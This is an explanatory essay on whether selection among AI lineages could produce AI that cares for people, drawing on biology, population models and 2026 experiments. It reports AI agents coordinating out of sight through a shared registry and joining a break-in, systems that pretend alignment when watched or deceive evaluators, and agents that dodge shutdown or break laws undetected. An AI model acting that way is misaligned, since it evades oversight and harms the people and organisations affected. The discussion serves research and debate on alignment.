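Crop plants have the same problem with the bacteria in their roots. Peas and soybeans feed bacteria called rhizobia, which live in small root lumps called nodules and turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. *An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from symbiotic microbes* (Denison and Muller, 2022) describes a model in which bacteria that supply more nitrogen do well if each plant has a single strain, because the plant grows larger and can support more of them. When several strains share a plant, as they usually do, a strain that supplies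 no nitrogen has the advantage. Plants keep such strains from taking over by cutting off resources to nodules that supply too little.

Most societies are like a plant with several strains, because their members use AI systems from competing developers. If each society had only one AI lineage, and that lineage could grow only when its own people prospered, it could gain from helping them without anyone singling it out. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports a related suggestion by Michael Hochberg and Paul Rainey that humans and AI could become so interdependent that selection acts on them as a unit. But a lineage that benefits from one society's success would gain nothing by helping other societies, and might gain by harming them if the societies compete.

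When there are several lineages, whom AI systems care about depends on what people choose to reward. In the theorem, the aligned action is any action that disadvantages the AI in itself but earns it support, so the result would apply equally to flattering users, curing malaria or obeying a dictator. If users supply all the rewards and judge an assistant by what it does for them, selection will favour AI that serves users.

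### Rewarding the right systems is also a public good

People have to find out which AI systems help society and give something up to support those systems. If this makes AI more helpful, everyone benefits, including people who did nothing. Targeting support in this way is therefore itself a public good, and people have an incentive to leave it to others.

Lo and Zhao model this with two types of people. Targeting people pay a cost $c_T$ and direct their support with above-chance accuracy, while everyone else supports AI instances at random. A fraction $\kappa$ of the benefit from aligned AI goes only to those who target. Targeting people grow in number relative to the others if

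$$\kappa\,\Lambda\,f^*\beta_+ > c_T$$

where $\Lambda$ measures how much AI affects human life and $\beta_+$ is the benefit of aligned activity. If everyone shares the benefit equally, $\kappa$ is zero and targeting dies out.

Even when targeting brings a private benefit, it works only if enough people do it. A few careful people among many careless ones hardly change the average accuracy that AI systems face, so no alignment follows and the careful people gain nothing. In the worked example with no rewards or self-repair, if people who target are right 90% of the time, more than 89% of the population would have to target before selection favored any alignment. If they never made mistakes, the threshold would be 71%.

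These numbers shouldn't be taken too literally. In the model, targeting is an inherited trait that spreads or dies out over human generations, while real people can change their habits in a week and governments can tax everyone to pay for inspectors. Such institutions are probably the best answer to the problem, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they left them out. But the incentive to free-ride doesn't depend on genes. A woman who wants an early appointment has little reason to give up an assistant that gets her one, even if she would prefer to live in a city where no assistant hoards slots.

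Targeting is easier for plants because withholding food from a nodule that supplies little nitrogen frees that food for other uses, so the plant benefits immediately. Plants are also quite good at targeting. In Underwood and Poole (2026), *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, pea plants hosted two nearly identical strains of bacteria, one of which supplied about half as much nitrogen. Nodules with the poorer strain stayed smaller even when the researchers divided the roots between two pots and put one strain in each. The plants must therefore have been comparing nodules across the whole root system.

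However, this comparison was relative. As the poorer strain took over more of the nodules on a plant, its nodules grew larger, until they were almost as big as the better strain's. If people also judge AI systems against the alternatives, a lineage that helps very little could escape any penalty once most of its rivals help just as little.

Plants are also limited in how accurately they can penalize bacteria that supply too little nitrogen. Denison and Muller cite an experiment in which researchers varied how much nitrogen the same bacteria could supply. Soybeans penalized nodules that supplied up to a third as much as the best ones, but mostly didn't penalize those that supplied half as much. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* points out that bacteria can also evolve new ways to cheat faster than a plant can evolve defenses, because they divide within hours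 while plants take months or years to reproduce. Lo and Zhao estimate that 25 to 120 AI cycles fit into one human generation.

### When AI can repair itself

Selection can also remove an AI lineage's need for human help. A lineage could spend its earnings on its own backup systems instead of on services to people. Both protect it against shocks, and selection favours whichever gives more protection for the same money. In the worked example with an accuracy of 0.9, each unit of earnings spent on helping people buys restoration worth $r h_H/c$, or eight times $h_H$. Once backup systems provide more than this per unit, the lineage does best by putting all its protective spending into them, and the aligned share drops to zero.

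AI's dependence on people can weaken even if the technology doesn't improve. If people have a fixed amount of restoration to give and the number of AI instances grows, each instance gets less. Suppose self-repair starts at 1% of what people provide for each instance. Once the AI population has grown a little more than sixfold, self-repair exceeds 6% of the human restoration each instance gets, which is enough to end alignment in the example. If AI can keep growing without human restoration, alignment never returns.

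Whether this dilution would happen depends on what AI systems need from people. Engineers can replace only so many broken chips in a week, but one software patch can repair a million copies as easily as ten. Lo and Zhao assume here that human help is limited, as with replacing chips, but elsewhere in the paper they assume that the same help can serve any number of systems, as with a patch.

Greater reliability also weakens the incentive. If better engineering halves the frequency of shocks, the best-case aligned share in the example falls from 0.20 to 0.10. Reliable AI also gives people less reason to keep the skills they would need to manage without it. Lo and Zhao's model of this has the same form. The share of people who stay independent is the chance of an AI failure in their generation divided by the cost of independence. If the chance is 3% and the cost is 30%, a tenth of people stay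 independent.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) raises a similar concern about whole societies. Economies and governments have so far needed human labor and participation. Once they can function without either, they may gradually serve human interests less, even if no AI system disobeys anyone.

### How much help people need to survive

A small aligned share may not do people much good if everything else AI does harms them. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows at the rate

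$$\gamma_H + \Lambda\,\bigl[f\beta_+ - (1-f)\beta_-\bigr]$$

where $\gamma_H$ is its growth rate without AI and $\beta_-$ is the harm from self-directed activity. As AI becomes more abundant relative to people, $\Lambda$ grows and the part in brackets matters more. If there is no limit to this influence, human growth stays positive only when the aligned share is at least

$$f_{\text{req}} = \frac{\beta_-}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}$$

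If aligned activity does as much good as self-directed activity does harm, at least half of all instances must be aligned. In the best case of the worked example without rewards, the aligned share is 0.20, so the harm must be no more than a quarter of the benefit. With a share of 0.08, the harm must be less than a tenth of the benefit.

Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters to see how often selection would produce enough alignment. The chance of a shock ranged from 0.1% to 5%, the disadvantage of helping ranged from 2% to 50%, and the AI systems had no self-repair. Selection favored some alignment in 7.9% of the combinations but enough for people in only 2.4%. When people also gave a 20% reward in normal cycles, that 2.4% rose to 36.4%. Lo and Zhao chose the ranges without data, and nobody has a record of shocks that would wipe out every AI instance people didn't restore,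 so these percentages aren't probabilities of human survival. The effect of the reward is more informative than the percentages themselves.

If AI can survive without people, the outcome can depend on luck. In one set of simulations, a growing human population could provide more restoration, which made helping people more valuable to AI lineages. But the AI population was also growing, and it did more harm while its aligned share was low. In one run, five shocks in the first human generation slowed the AI population, and by the fourth generation the aligned share was high enough for the human population to keep growing. In another run with the same starting point but only one early shock, the AI population grew too quickly, alignment disappeared and the human population declined towards zero. The aligned share reached the required level within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 such runs.

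AI that can't repair itself at all is safer but still dangerous. As people become scarce, they can no longer restore AI systems after shocks, so the AI population collapses and people recover. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population can't fall to zero in this case. It could still fall a long way before the AI population collapsed, and in their simulation the AI population later grew back.

### Copies that think alike

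The hedging result requires a lineage's instances to share their disasters but make their choices independently. Shared disasters are plausible. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that agents built on the same language model can all fail on the same input. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weaker models from the same company. Errors shared across companies fit Lo and Zhao's model, in which a shock hits every lineage at once, although a bad trading decision is much less serious than a failure that stops all the copies working.

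Models that fail alike probably also act alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 25 language models' answers to open-ended questions and found heavy overlap, both among answers from the same model and between different models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that much of this overlap arises because answers to the same question resemble each other anyway. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the original study's similarity threshold. But pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so the shared question may not explain all of the similarity.

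Agents can also coordinate deliberately. Brennan and colleagues describe a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which roughly 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, found a software registry they could all reach and used it as a message board. About 700 of them later took part in a break-in at another company, Hugging Face.

In Lo and Zhao's model, if all instances of a lineage take the same action in each cycle, selection favors either full alignment or none. This coordination makes the outcome depend much more on accurate targeting. In the worked example without rewards or self-repair, it raises the aligned share from 0.20 to 1 if targeting is perfect, but lowers it from 0.08 to zero if targeting is 90% accurate. With coordination, targeting would have to be more than 99.4% accurate to produce any alignment.

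### How long selection would take

The theorem describes the eventual outcome of selection, which may be too far off to matter. Suppose a lineage with the favored share of 0.08 starts outnumbered a hundred to one by a fully self-directed lineage. By Lo and Zhao's formula for the speed of selection, the favored lineage would need at least 2,300 cycles on average to catch up. Even if each cycle took only three months, that would be more than 550 years.

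A reward in normal cycles works much faster, because it favors aligned instances all the time and not only after a shock. With a 20% reward and the same accuracy, the minimum average time for a fully aligned lineage to catch up falls to about 46 cycles. People who want selection to produce helpful AI within their lifetimes would therefore have to rely mainly on rewards in normal cycles.

Slow selection can also help by delaying the loss of alignment after human control ends. Lo and Zhao simulated AI populations that had become mostly aligned under human control and then lost that control. Over the next 50 cycles, the average aligned share stayed at 0.87 or higher in all three cases they tried, although selection was pushing it towards values between 0.20 and 0.48. Alignment can decline faster when people support instances at random. In that case, if helping puts fully aligned instances at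 a 5% disadvantage per cycle, their ratio to self-directed instances falls by about 92% over 50 cycles.

### What the numbers leave out

The equation for human population growth is an assumption, and its two constants, $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$, represent everything AI might do to people. The equation also counts people rather than measuring how well they live. Birth rates have fallen in most countries as those countries became richer, so an AI system that made everyone healthy and prosperous might count as harmful in the model. These problems affect the results about survival and about who targets, but not Theorem 1, which uses only the number of copies that AI instances leave.

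The model doesn't represent motives, which is a more serious gap for anyone interested in care. It treats caring and calculating helpers alike. An aligned share of 0.08 would be an odd result for a care drive. It could mean that 8% of a lineage's copies care about people, but copies with the same weights would normally have the same motives. A single policy that helps on some occasions and not on others seems a more natural reading. Full alignment, which requires either an adequate reward or very favorable conditions for the hedge, fits a care drive better, but it fits a calculating helper equally well.

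Such a helper might do better by helping only when watched, as it could with reputation. This can't happen in the model because the targeting accuracy is fixed in advance. Lo and Zhao relax this assumption in a separate version without shocks or rewards, where people penalize instances they judge to be self-directed and some instances give up copies to look aligned. Suppose people misjudge instances that don't pretend one time in ten, and helping reduces an instance's copies by 10% while pretending reduces them by 15%. Real helpers then leave the most copies only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an instance's copies. With a smaller penalty, openly self-directed instances leave more copies than real helpers. With a larger one, pretenders do, because they always escape the penalty while a tenth of the real helpers don't.

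Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their successors while people decide which systems get computing power. In this model, if deceiving its evaluators adds to a system's fitness, selection favours deception alongside real ability. Targeting accuracy would then tend to fall as AI systems improved. In the worked example without rewards, a fall from 90% to 85% is enough to end selection for helping people.

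## How selection for fitness produces care for the wrong thing

Selection can go wrong without any AI system deceiving anyone. If what gets a system copied is only loosely connected to how well people do, honest developers and satisfied customers can still produce a population of systems that serves people a little worse each year. An equation from population genetics gives the exact conditions for this.

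### The Price equation

George Price, an American chemist who taught himself genetics, published the equation in 1970. Let $z_i$ be some trait of variant $i$, such as how much it improves its users' lives, and let $w_i$ be the number of copies it leaves. A bar marks the average over the whole population. The change in the average trait from one round to the next is

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_i, z_i)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)}{\bar w}$$

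The first term is the effect of selection. The covariance is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. It is zero if the trait is unrelated to copying or if all variants have the same amount of it. The second term is the effect of imperfect inheritance, where $\Delta z_i$ is the difference in the trait between a variant and its copies. In a market for AI, this term includes every deliberate change that developers make to a successor. The equation is true by definition, so selection can raise the average level of care only to the extent that variants with more care are copied more.

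Suppose three assistants are equally common. One is hard to stop using, one tells people when they have done enough for the day, and one is in between.

| Assistant | Copies next round for each copy now | Welfare of its users (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to put down | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| In between | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Sends people home | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Average fitness is 1 and average welfare is 0.60. The covariance is

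$$\frac{1.2\times0.4 + 1.0\times0.6 + 0.8\times0.8}{3} - 1.0\times0.60 \approx -0.027$$

Average welfare therefore falls to about 0.57 after one round and 0.43 after ten. It falls because there are more copies of the assistant that does least for its users, although no assistant has become worse. To cancel the first round's loss, developers would have to improve every assistant by 0.027 before releasing the next version, and keep making such improvements to hold welfare steady.

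A positive covariance isn't safe either, because it can change as new variants appear. Suppose we swap the retention figures, so that the assistant with a welfare score of 0.8 now leaves 1.2 copies and the one with 0.4 leaves only 0.8. We also add a fourth assistant, which starts as one copy in a thousand. It imitates the signs of good help so well that it leaves 1.4 copies, but its users' welfare is only 0.3. Over the first 15 rounds, average welfare climbs from 0.60 to 0.77 and the imitator stays below 3% of the population, so anyone who stopped the trial there would conclude that selection produces helpful assistants. By round 50, the imitator dominates and average welfare has fallen to 0.37.

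The trait $z$ could also stand for the strength of a care drive instead of welfare. The covariance is then likely to be even weaker, because the drive affects copying only through several steps. The drive has to change what the assistant does, users or buyers have to notice the change, and they have to respond by keeping the assistant. If any of these steps fails, selection does not act on the drive.

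### Cues that others can exploit

Because parental care responds to cues and not to the offspring's welfare itself, another species can obtain it by producing the same cues.

A newly hatched common cuckoo pushes the other eggs and chicks out of the nest. Its foster parents, often reed warblers, then feed it until it is several times their own size. *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls that mimic a brood* (Davies, Kilner and Noble, 1998) shows that a single cuckoo chick gets as much food as a whole brood by sounding like many hungry chicks at once. The researchers put a blackbird or song thrush chick about as large as a cuckoo into reed warblers' nests, and the warblers brought it less food than they bring a cuckoo. When the researchers played recordings of a cuckoo's begging beside the nest, the warblers fed the chick at the rate they would feed a cuckoo. Recordings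 of a full brood of reed warblers had the same effect.

In 1993 the biologist Arnon Lotem offered one explanation for why the warblers have not evolved to recognize such a large impostor. A bird could learn what its chicks look like from its first brood and reject anything different later. But if a cuckoo chick had pushed the others out of that first nest, the bird would learn to accept cuckoos and reject its own young for the rest of its life. Where most nests contain no cuckoo, accepting whatever hatches can be the better rule. Selection can therefore leave even an obvious weakness in place when the available remedies would lose more offspring than the weakness does.

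Cues can also fail when nothing is exploiting them. In the mid-twentieth century, the zoologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues found that an oystercatcher, a shore bird, will try to sit on an artificial egg much bigger than its own and ignore the real one. Herring gull chicks, which peck at a red spot on the parent's bill to get food, peck even more at a thin red rod with white bands. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli. They work because selection shapes a response only through the situations an animal meets. If the larger of two real eggs is usually the healthier, a preference for larger eggs spreads, and a bird gains nothing from an upper limit on that preference unless giant eggs appear in its environment.

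An AI system selected for its response to users' distress or gratitude could have the same gaps. Its supernormal stimulus might be a user who describes every inconvenience as a catastrophe, or a program that writes more touching messages than any person would. The system would give them more effort than they needed, and its care could be sincere. People who give it no cues, like the nineteen patients at the clinic, would be worse off.

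### Meeting the target by an unwanted route

Even if people choose the trait to select for, selection may produce it in a way they would have rejected. The best-known case involves flour beetles.

In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that many animals hold back from breeding when their group might outgrow its food. Most biologists came to doubt that selection between groups is strong enough in nature to produce such restraint, but an experimenter can make it as strong as they like. In the 1970s Michael Wade tested whether group selection could work at all, and found that it could. He kept many separate populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*, counted the adults in each every 37 days, and used the populations with the most or the fewest adults to found the next set. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and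 colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size 20.

Goldsby and colleagues report that cannibalism rose when Wade propagated small populations of beetles and fell when he propagated large ones. *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* specifies that population size evolved through larvae eating eggs, a behavior with a genetic basis. Someone who hoped for restraint might have expected the beetles in the small populations to lay fewer eggs and leave each other alone.

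Wade selected populations only by their size. Eating eggs and laying fewer of them both make a population smaller, so selection between populations favored both. Within a population, however, a beetle that lays fewer eggs leaves fewer offspring, while one that eats its neighbors' eggs gets a meal and has fewer competitors. Competition within populations therefore favored eating eggs over laying fewer.

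Cannibalism was not the only factor. In his first report on the experiment, published in 1976, Wade also found changes in fertility, body weight and development time. Control populations that he did not select for size also shrank, from more than 200 adults to about 50, so part of the decline to 20 would have happened without that selection. But in a review of *Adaptation in Metapopulations*, Wade's book about his life's work, Queller (2017) says that cannibalism turned out to be the key trait behind the strong responses to group selection.

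Queller finds the other half of the experiment encouraging. Selecting for productive groups made beetles eat each other less, even though group members had a relatedness of perhaps only 1/10, which is lower than biologists usually study when they look for cooperation. He also wonders whether the response was so strong in the laboratory because group selection has been weak in nature. Strong group selection there would already have used up the variation that Wade's selection worked on.

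The two halves of Wade's experiment differ only in the number he selected for, so much depends on which ways of reaching a target are available. Muir's hens couldn't have raised their survival rate by killing their cage-mates, because he counted every hen's death. A company that selected assistants for a low number of complaints would be in Wade's position, because one assistant could reach the target by solving people's problems and another by making the complaints page hard to find.

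Restraint can evolve if the target is hard to reach without it. Goldsby and colleagues studied 400 groups of self-copying computer programs. A program ran two to four times as fast if it performed one of five logic tasks. The hardest task gave the largest speedup, so the programs doing it tended to crowd out the rest of their group. But at regular intervals the researchers drew five groups at random and copied whichever performed the widest range of tasks. Under both pressures, groups performed an average of 4.5 of the five tasks, compared with 0.8 when there was only competition within groups. Some groups did this with a single lineage whose members took different roles. In groups with several lineages, those whose roles gave the largest speedups reproduced less than they could have, which let the others survive. The researchers hadn't scored restraint, but a group that lost its other lineages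 would also have lost their tasks, and then lost to groups that performed more.

### Substitutes for the people it was meant for

Even a care drive that aims at someone's welfare can shift to a different recipient. People already give parental care to cats and dogs, which are cheaper than children and never grow up. Critics of the online plan to grow a care drive expect something similar from a very capable AI. If it wants to look after small, needy creatures, it could create dependants that are needier and more rewarding than humans, just as the giant egg is more attractive than a real one. It could do this without any change in its motives, once it discovered what satisfied them best.

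Pets also illustrate a milder danger. Owners neuter animals they love, and breeders have shaped dogs to suit human tastes, sometimes at the expense of the dogs' health. An AI devoted to people might likewise prefer to keep them but change them to be easier to look after.

Defenders of the plan reply that attached parents refuse such trades. A couple might well choose a dog over having a child, but once they have the child, almost nobody could persuade them to exchange it for a more charming one, or to have an operation that would stop them from minding its loss. Hinton relies on the same fact when he says that a mother wouldn't switch off her maternal instincts. The defenders add that engineers who understood how attachment works might make it even stronger than it is in people.

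This seems right about parents, but attachment protects only the individuals it has already formed to, and pet owners can be just as loyal to their pets. Loving one child doesn't commit anybody to having another. An AI attached to everyone alive today could look after all of them faithfully and still not want any more humans to follow them. Its makers could try to make it care about humanity in general, but then it would have no particular individual to be loyal to, and it would need some criterion for what counts as human, which brings back the problem of cues. AI lineages also turn over quickly, so each new version would have to inherit the attachment or form it again.

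### An exploit in a virtual Petri dish

The examples so far come from animals or from argument. In two experiments published in 2026, artificial selection favored an unwanted way of meeting the selection criterion. Neither was about care, but both used the kind of process that people would have to rely on to produce it.

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) simulates a single-celled creature moving in a dish with a patch of food. A simple controller steers the body for a limited lifetime, measured by a clock that runs twenty times more slowly near the food. When the controller's time is up, a mutated copy of another controller that is still alive takes over the body. Controllers that keep the body near food therefore last longer and leave more copies. They receive no reward and no information about their remaining time. Each version of the experiment had 2,048 lineages and ran for 100 lifetimes,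 and Shkolnikov repeated it three times.

The controllers had sensors that could have guided them to the food. The body also received a weak automatic push towards the food's estimated position. In the first world, this estimate was good enough to bring the body close. Selection then improved on this by producing controllers that pushed backwards almost constantly. This kept the body too slow for its heading to update, so it always faced the same way, and the two pushes together held it just inside the edge of the food patch.

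Shkolnikov first interpreted the improvement as steering. To test this, he replaced the evolved controller with a fixed backward force that used no sensors, and it did equally well. A steering controller he built by hand did better than either, so the exploit was a solution that selection could reach easily, but not the best one.

He then redesigned the world so that the automatic push relied on out-of-date estimates. A constant force could now keep the body near food for at most 40.5% of the time. Controllers with only twenty adjustable numbers evolved to use the food sensor and reached 68%, 74% and 86% in the three runs, compared with 67% for the hand-built controller. They did much worse when he cut off their information about the food's direction.

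The second world is encouraging for anyone who wants to evolve care, because selection found the intended solution once the designer had closed off the easier one. But he could do that only after discovering the exploit in the first world, where it had looked from outside like the behavior he wanted. Whether a body is near food is also very simple to measure. Many more mechanisms could lead an agent to keep its simulated baby alive, and only some of them would involve anything like concern for the baby.

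Closing off an exploit once might not be enough if selection continues. In a third world, Shkolnikov waited until the controllers could steer, then swapped the sensor's left and right. Populations that could no longer evolve kept steering the wrong way and spent less than 1% of their time near food. In all three runs, populations that could still evolve adapted to the swap and again did better than any constant push could. He points out that the same flexibility might let selection remove good behavior once it stops helping a system persist. His experiment didn't test this, and three runs of each version are too few to show how often any of these outcomes would occur.

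### A market that charged by the word

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) used real language models in a more commercial setting. Twenty agents answered arithmetic questions for money over 25 rounds, typically calculating the product of two five-digit numbers minus the product of two others. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. An agent went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

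One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other ignored mistakes but charged 1 unit per token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). The two markets were about equally harsh at the start. Agents initially got 37% of answers right and wrote about 310 tokens, so the average agent lost around 215 units per round in the first market and 209 in the second, a rate that would bankrupt it in its fifth round. To break even, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right in the first market or write no more than 100 tokens in the second.

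The agents could not work any of this out, because they were not told that they were in a market, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that reworded the prompts had no information about the payment rules either, so any adaptation had to come from which prompts survived.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. They also ran a neutral version with no money, in which two randomly chosen agents disappeared each round and randomly chosen parents supplied the new prompts.

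| Version | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Fining errors produced accurate agents, but charging for tokens produced agents that wrote half as much and were nearly always wrong, although nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers. This happened because the model does such sums far better when it writes out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens was 0.82. Agents whose prompts told them to show their working therefore went bankrupt, while agents with prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" survived. In eight of the ten runs with a token charge, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. The average agent was still losing about 60 units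 a round by then, so longer runs would probably have selected for even shorter answers.

The neutral version makes the result convincing. When survival is random, the covariance in the Price equation is zero on average, so any consistent change must come from the other term, the differences between parents and copies. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in this version. The rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but it may mean that a model asked to vary a prompt tends to make it more careful and elaborate. If so, rewording raised accuracy while the token charge lowered it, and the fairest measure of the charge's effect is the gap in the final round between 10% with the charge and 67% in the neutral version. That gap is more than twice the fall from 37% to 10%.

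By the same reasoning, some of the rise to 94% could have come from rewording rather than from the fines. Rewording can't explain all of it, because the difference between 94% and 67% is significant. Rewording also had fewer chances to help in this market, where fewer than one agent per round went bankrupt. The increase in tokens, however, was not clearly larger than in the neutral version.

Accuracy here is in the same position as care would be in a real market. An assistant that considers who else an action affects, or asks a question before acting, uses more tokens than one that simply acts. If these habits make it more expensive and buyers choose on price, selection would remove them even though nobody objects to them. Pilgrim and colleagues note that most real AI systems operate under some cost or limit on tokens.

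Real customers would soon abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, but the experiment deliberately left out this correction. It also used one model and one kind of task, and it didn't test a market that both charged for tokens and fined errors. Real customers can make the correction only where they can check the result, and a sum is much easier to check than whether an assistant treated strangers fairly. The market with fines suggests that selection could quickly produce considerate assistants if somebody could detect and fine inconsiderate ones.

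### Whether humans are an example

Many researchers regard the human species as the most important evidence that selection produces the wrong goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out the argument. A process that searches for programs with high scores may find one that itself searches for the actions that best serve some goal. Because the outer process selects programs only by their results, any goal that led to high scores during the search could survive, including one that would produce different results under new conditions.

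Natural selection is an outer process that produced human minds. It favored people who left many descendants, yet hardly anyone aims to maximize copies of their genes. People want food, sex, comfort, friends and the well-being of the children they have. In ancestral conditions, pursuing these things led to descendants. With reliable contraception it often doesn't, and people who use contraception rarely feel they are defeating their own purpose.

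Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a search would settle on such stand-ins because an agent tends to perform better with simple goals it can apply at once than with the real objective, as long as those goals also serve the objective. A baby that dislikes pain, for example, can react to a stubbed toe without working out how it affects its chances of having grandchildren, as it would have to if it cared only about spreading its genes.

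The example complicates the case for evolving care, because parental love is itself a stand-in for fitness. Hinton's hopes depend on such a drive persisting when it no longer increases fitness, as parental love does in people who adopt.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, replied in several posts in 2023, including *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The sharp left turn is a predicted point at which AI systems' abilities suddenly extend to new areas but their good behavior does not. Pope mainly argues that evolution had much less control over human values than developers have over a neural network. Evolution could change only the genome, which influences how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding but doesn't contain the values a person acquires over a lifetime. Everything the person has learned disappears at death. Training, by contrast, adjusts the network itself,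 directly in response to its behavior. On this view, a better precedent for AI training is how a person's values develop from their own rewards and experience.

Pope also disputes that modern humans are a case of goals failing in a new environment. People who love ice cream grew up with it, and their brains rewarded them for eating it. They did not arrive from the Stone Age with goals already fixed. The lesson for developers is then the more ordinary one of not rewarding an AI for things they don't want it to do.

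These replies have some force against using human evolution to predict what ordinary training will do. They don't do much to defend a proposal to evolve care, because it would bring back the indirect control that Pope thinks makes evolution a bad precedent. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, for example, selection acted on small reward networks, and each agent then learned its behavior from the rewards, so the networks resembled a genome that shapes a brain. Methods like Qiu and colleagues', which nudge all of a model's weights towards higher scores, are closer to training, so the objection applies less to them. If Pope is right that indirect control explains why people don't pursue fitness, someone who wants to instill a particular motive has a reason to prefer training to selection.

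In *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI, disputed the claim that humans are misaligned with fitness. He argued that we should judge alignment by results, not by what people say they want, and that by this measure humans have done extraordinarily well. The population has grown from perhaps a few million at the end of the last ice age to more than 8 billion today. If greater intelligence had separated human behavior from reproduction, the population should have collapsed as people became more capable. Instead, wanting sex and loving children have so far been enough to keep it growing.

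Critics can answer that this measures ability as much as alignment. A species that can farm and make vaccines could become very numerous while caring only a little about reproduction. If people wanted as many descendants as possible, they would behave very differently. Men would compete to donate to sperm banks, for instance. But Cannell is arguing against the prediction of a catastrophic break, so he only needs humans to be successful at spreading their genes, not to be perfect maximizers. A more serious problem is that the test isn't over. Birth rates have fallen below the replacement level in much of the world, and they began to fall once people had the wealth and technology to act on their other desires. Selection may eventually favor people who want larger families, but that would take many generations.

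Even if Cannell is right about humans, his conclusion is little reason for optimism about AI that a market selects. He judges humans by how well they serve their own fitness. An AI lineage that met the same standard would be very good at getting itself copied, whether or not it made people's lives better. In the invented market with three assistants, the one that was hard to put down was the best aligned in Cannell's sense, but its users were the worst off.

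## What selection already does to language models

The researchers who have argued most about AI and evolution all accept that language models meet the minimal conditions for selection. They disagree about whether selection favors machines that look after themselves or ones that please people. The answer depends largely on who decides which models get copied.

### Competition between companies

Hendrycks (2023), the best-known pessimist, begins his argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* with businesses. A company that lets AI agents write its advertising, and later set its strategy, will tend to beat a rival that checks every decision. Control therefore passes to AI gradually, without anyone deciding to give it up.

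Companies also choose between agents. Suppose one agent follows the rule "never break the law" and another follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things that are illegal. If it judges the risks well, its owner earns more and other companies copy the agent.

Hendrycks expects several other traits to spread in the same way. People adopt AIs that are useful, but also AIs that only appear useful. A company is more likely to drop an agent it can easily switch off than one its daily operations have come to depend on. People will be outraged when somebody proposes to delete an AI that is charming or imitates a dead relative. None of this requires a selfish motive. Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if its behavior spreads it at the expense of others, and his examples include a system that takes over people's jobs without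 knowing what a human is.

He also considers the mechanisms that widened care in animals, and thinks they won't help people. Reciprocity works only while humans have something to offer, and he notes that humans rarely cooperate with ravens. Kinship would make AI systems favor each other. Group selection would favor AI-only groups once humans no longer contributed anything. Lo and Zhao's model supports the point about reciprocity, except where people's rewards are large enough.

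Hendrycks argues that very intelligent AI systems would reason their way to treating people well only if three things happened to be true: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the AI acts on them. An AI that concluded it should maximize pleasure, for example, might replace people with machines that feel more of it.

The example of the two agents is not very convincing because it assumes that breaking the law usually benefits the agent. If courts, insurers and customers punish lawbreaking heavily enough, the extra options are worth very little. Hendrycks's historical evidence doesn't show selfishness spreading either. He points out that researchers abandoned programs like Deep Blue, the IBM system that beat the world chess champion in 1997, for neural networks whose workings nobody fully understands. Competition did remove a safety property there, because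 the networks performed better, but a system that is harder to understand isn't necessarily more likely to act to preserve itself.

Hendrycks has a better reply to the objection that humans do the selecting. He argues that developers may be free to choose any model, but a company that keeps choosing safety over performance loses customers. He therefore sees little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, and thinks nearly all commercial AI development can count as natural selection.

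### Bred like dogs

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, think this distinction is what matters. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people often killed dogs that attacked them, or at least didn't breed from those dogs. An instinct for self-preservation almost always benefits a wild animal, whereas a domestic animal benefits from whatever traits its breeder wants.

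Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is fully domesticated, because people decide what to build, release and discard. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild.

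They also argue that AI development is far from typical natural selection in other ways. Companies borrow ideas from each other, which mixes their models' lines of descent, and engineers often make large, deliberate changes instead of waiting for small random ones. This makes it harder for selfishness to build up over many generations, and it should make it harder for a care drive to do so too.

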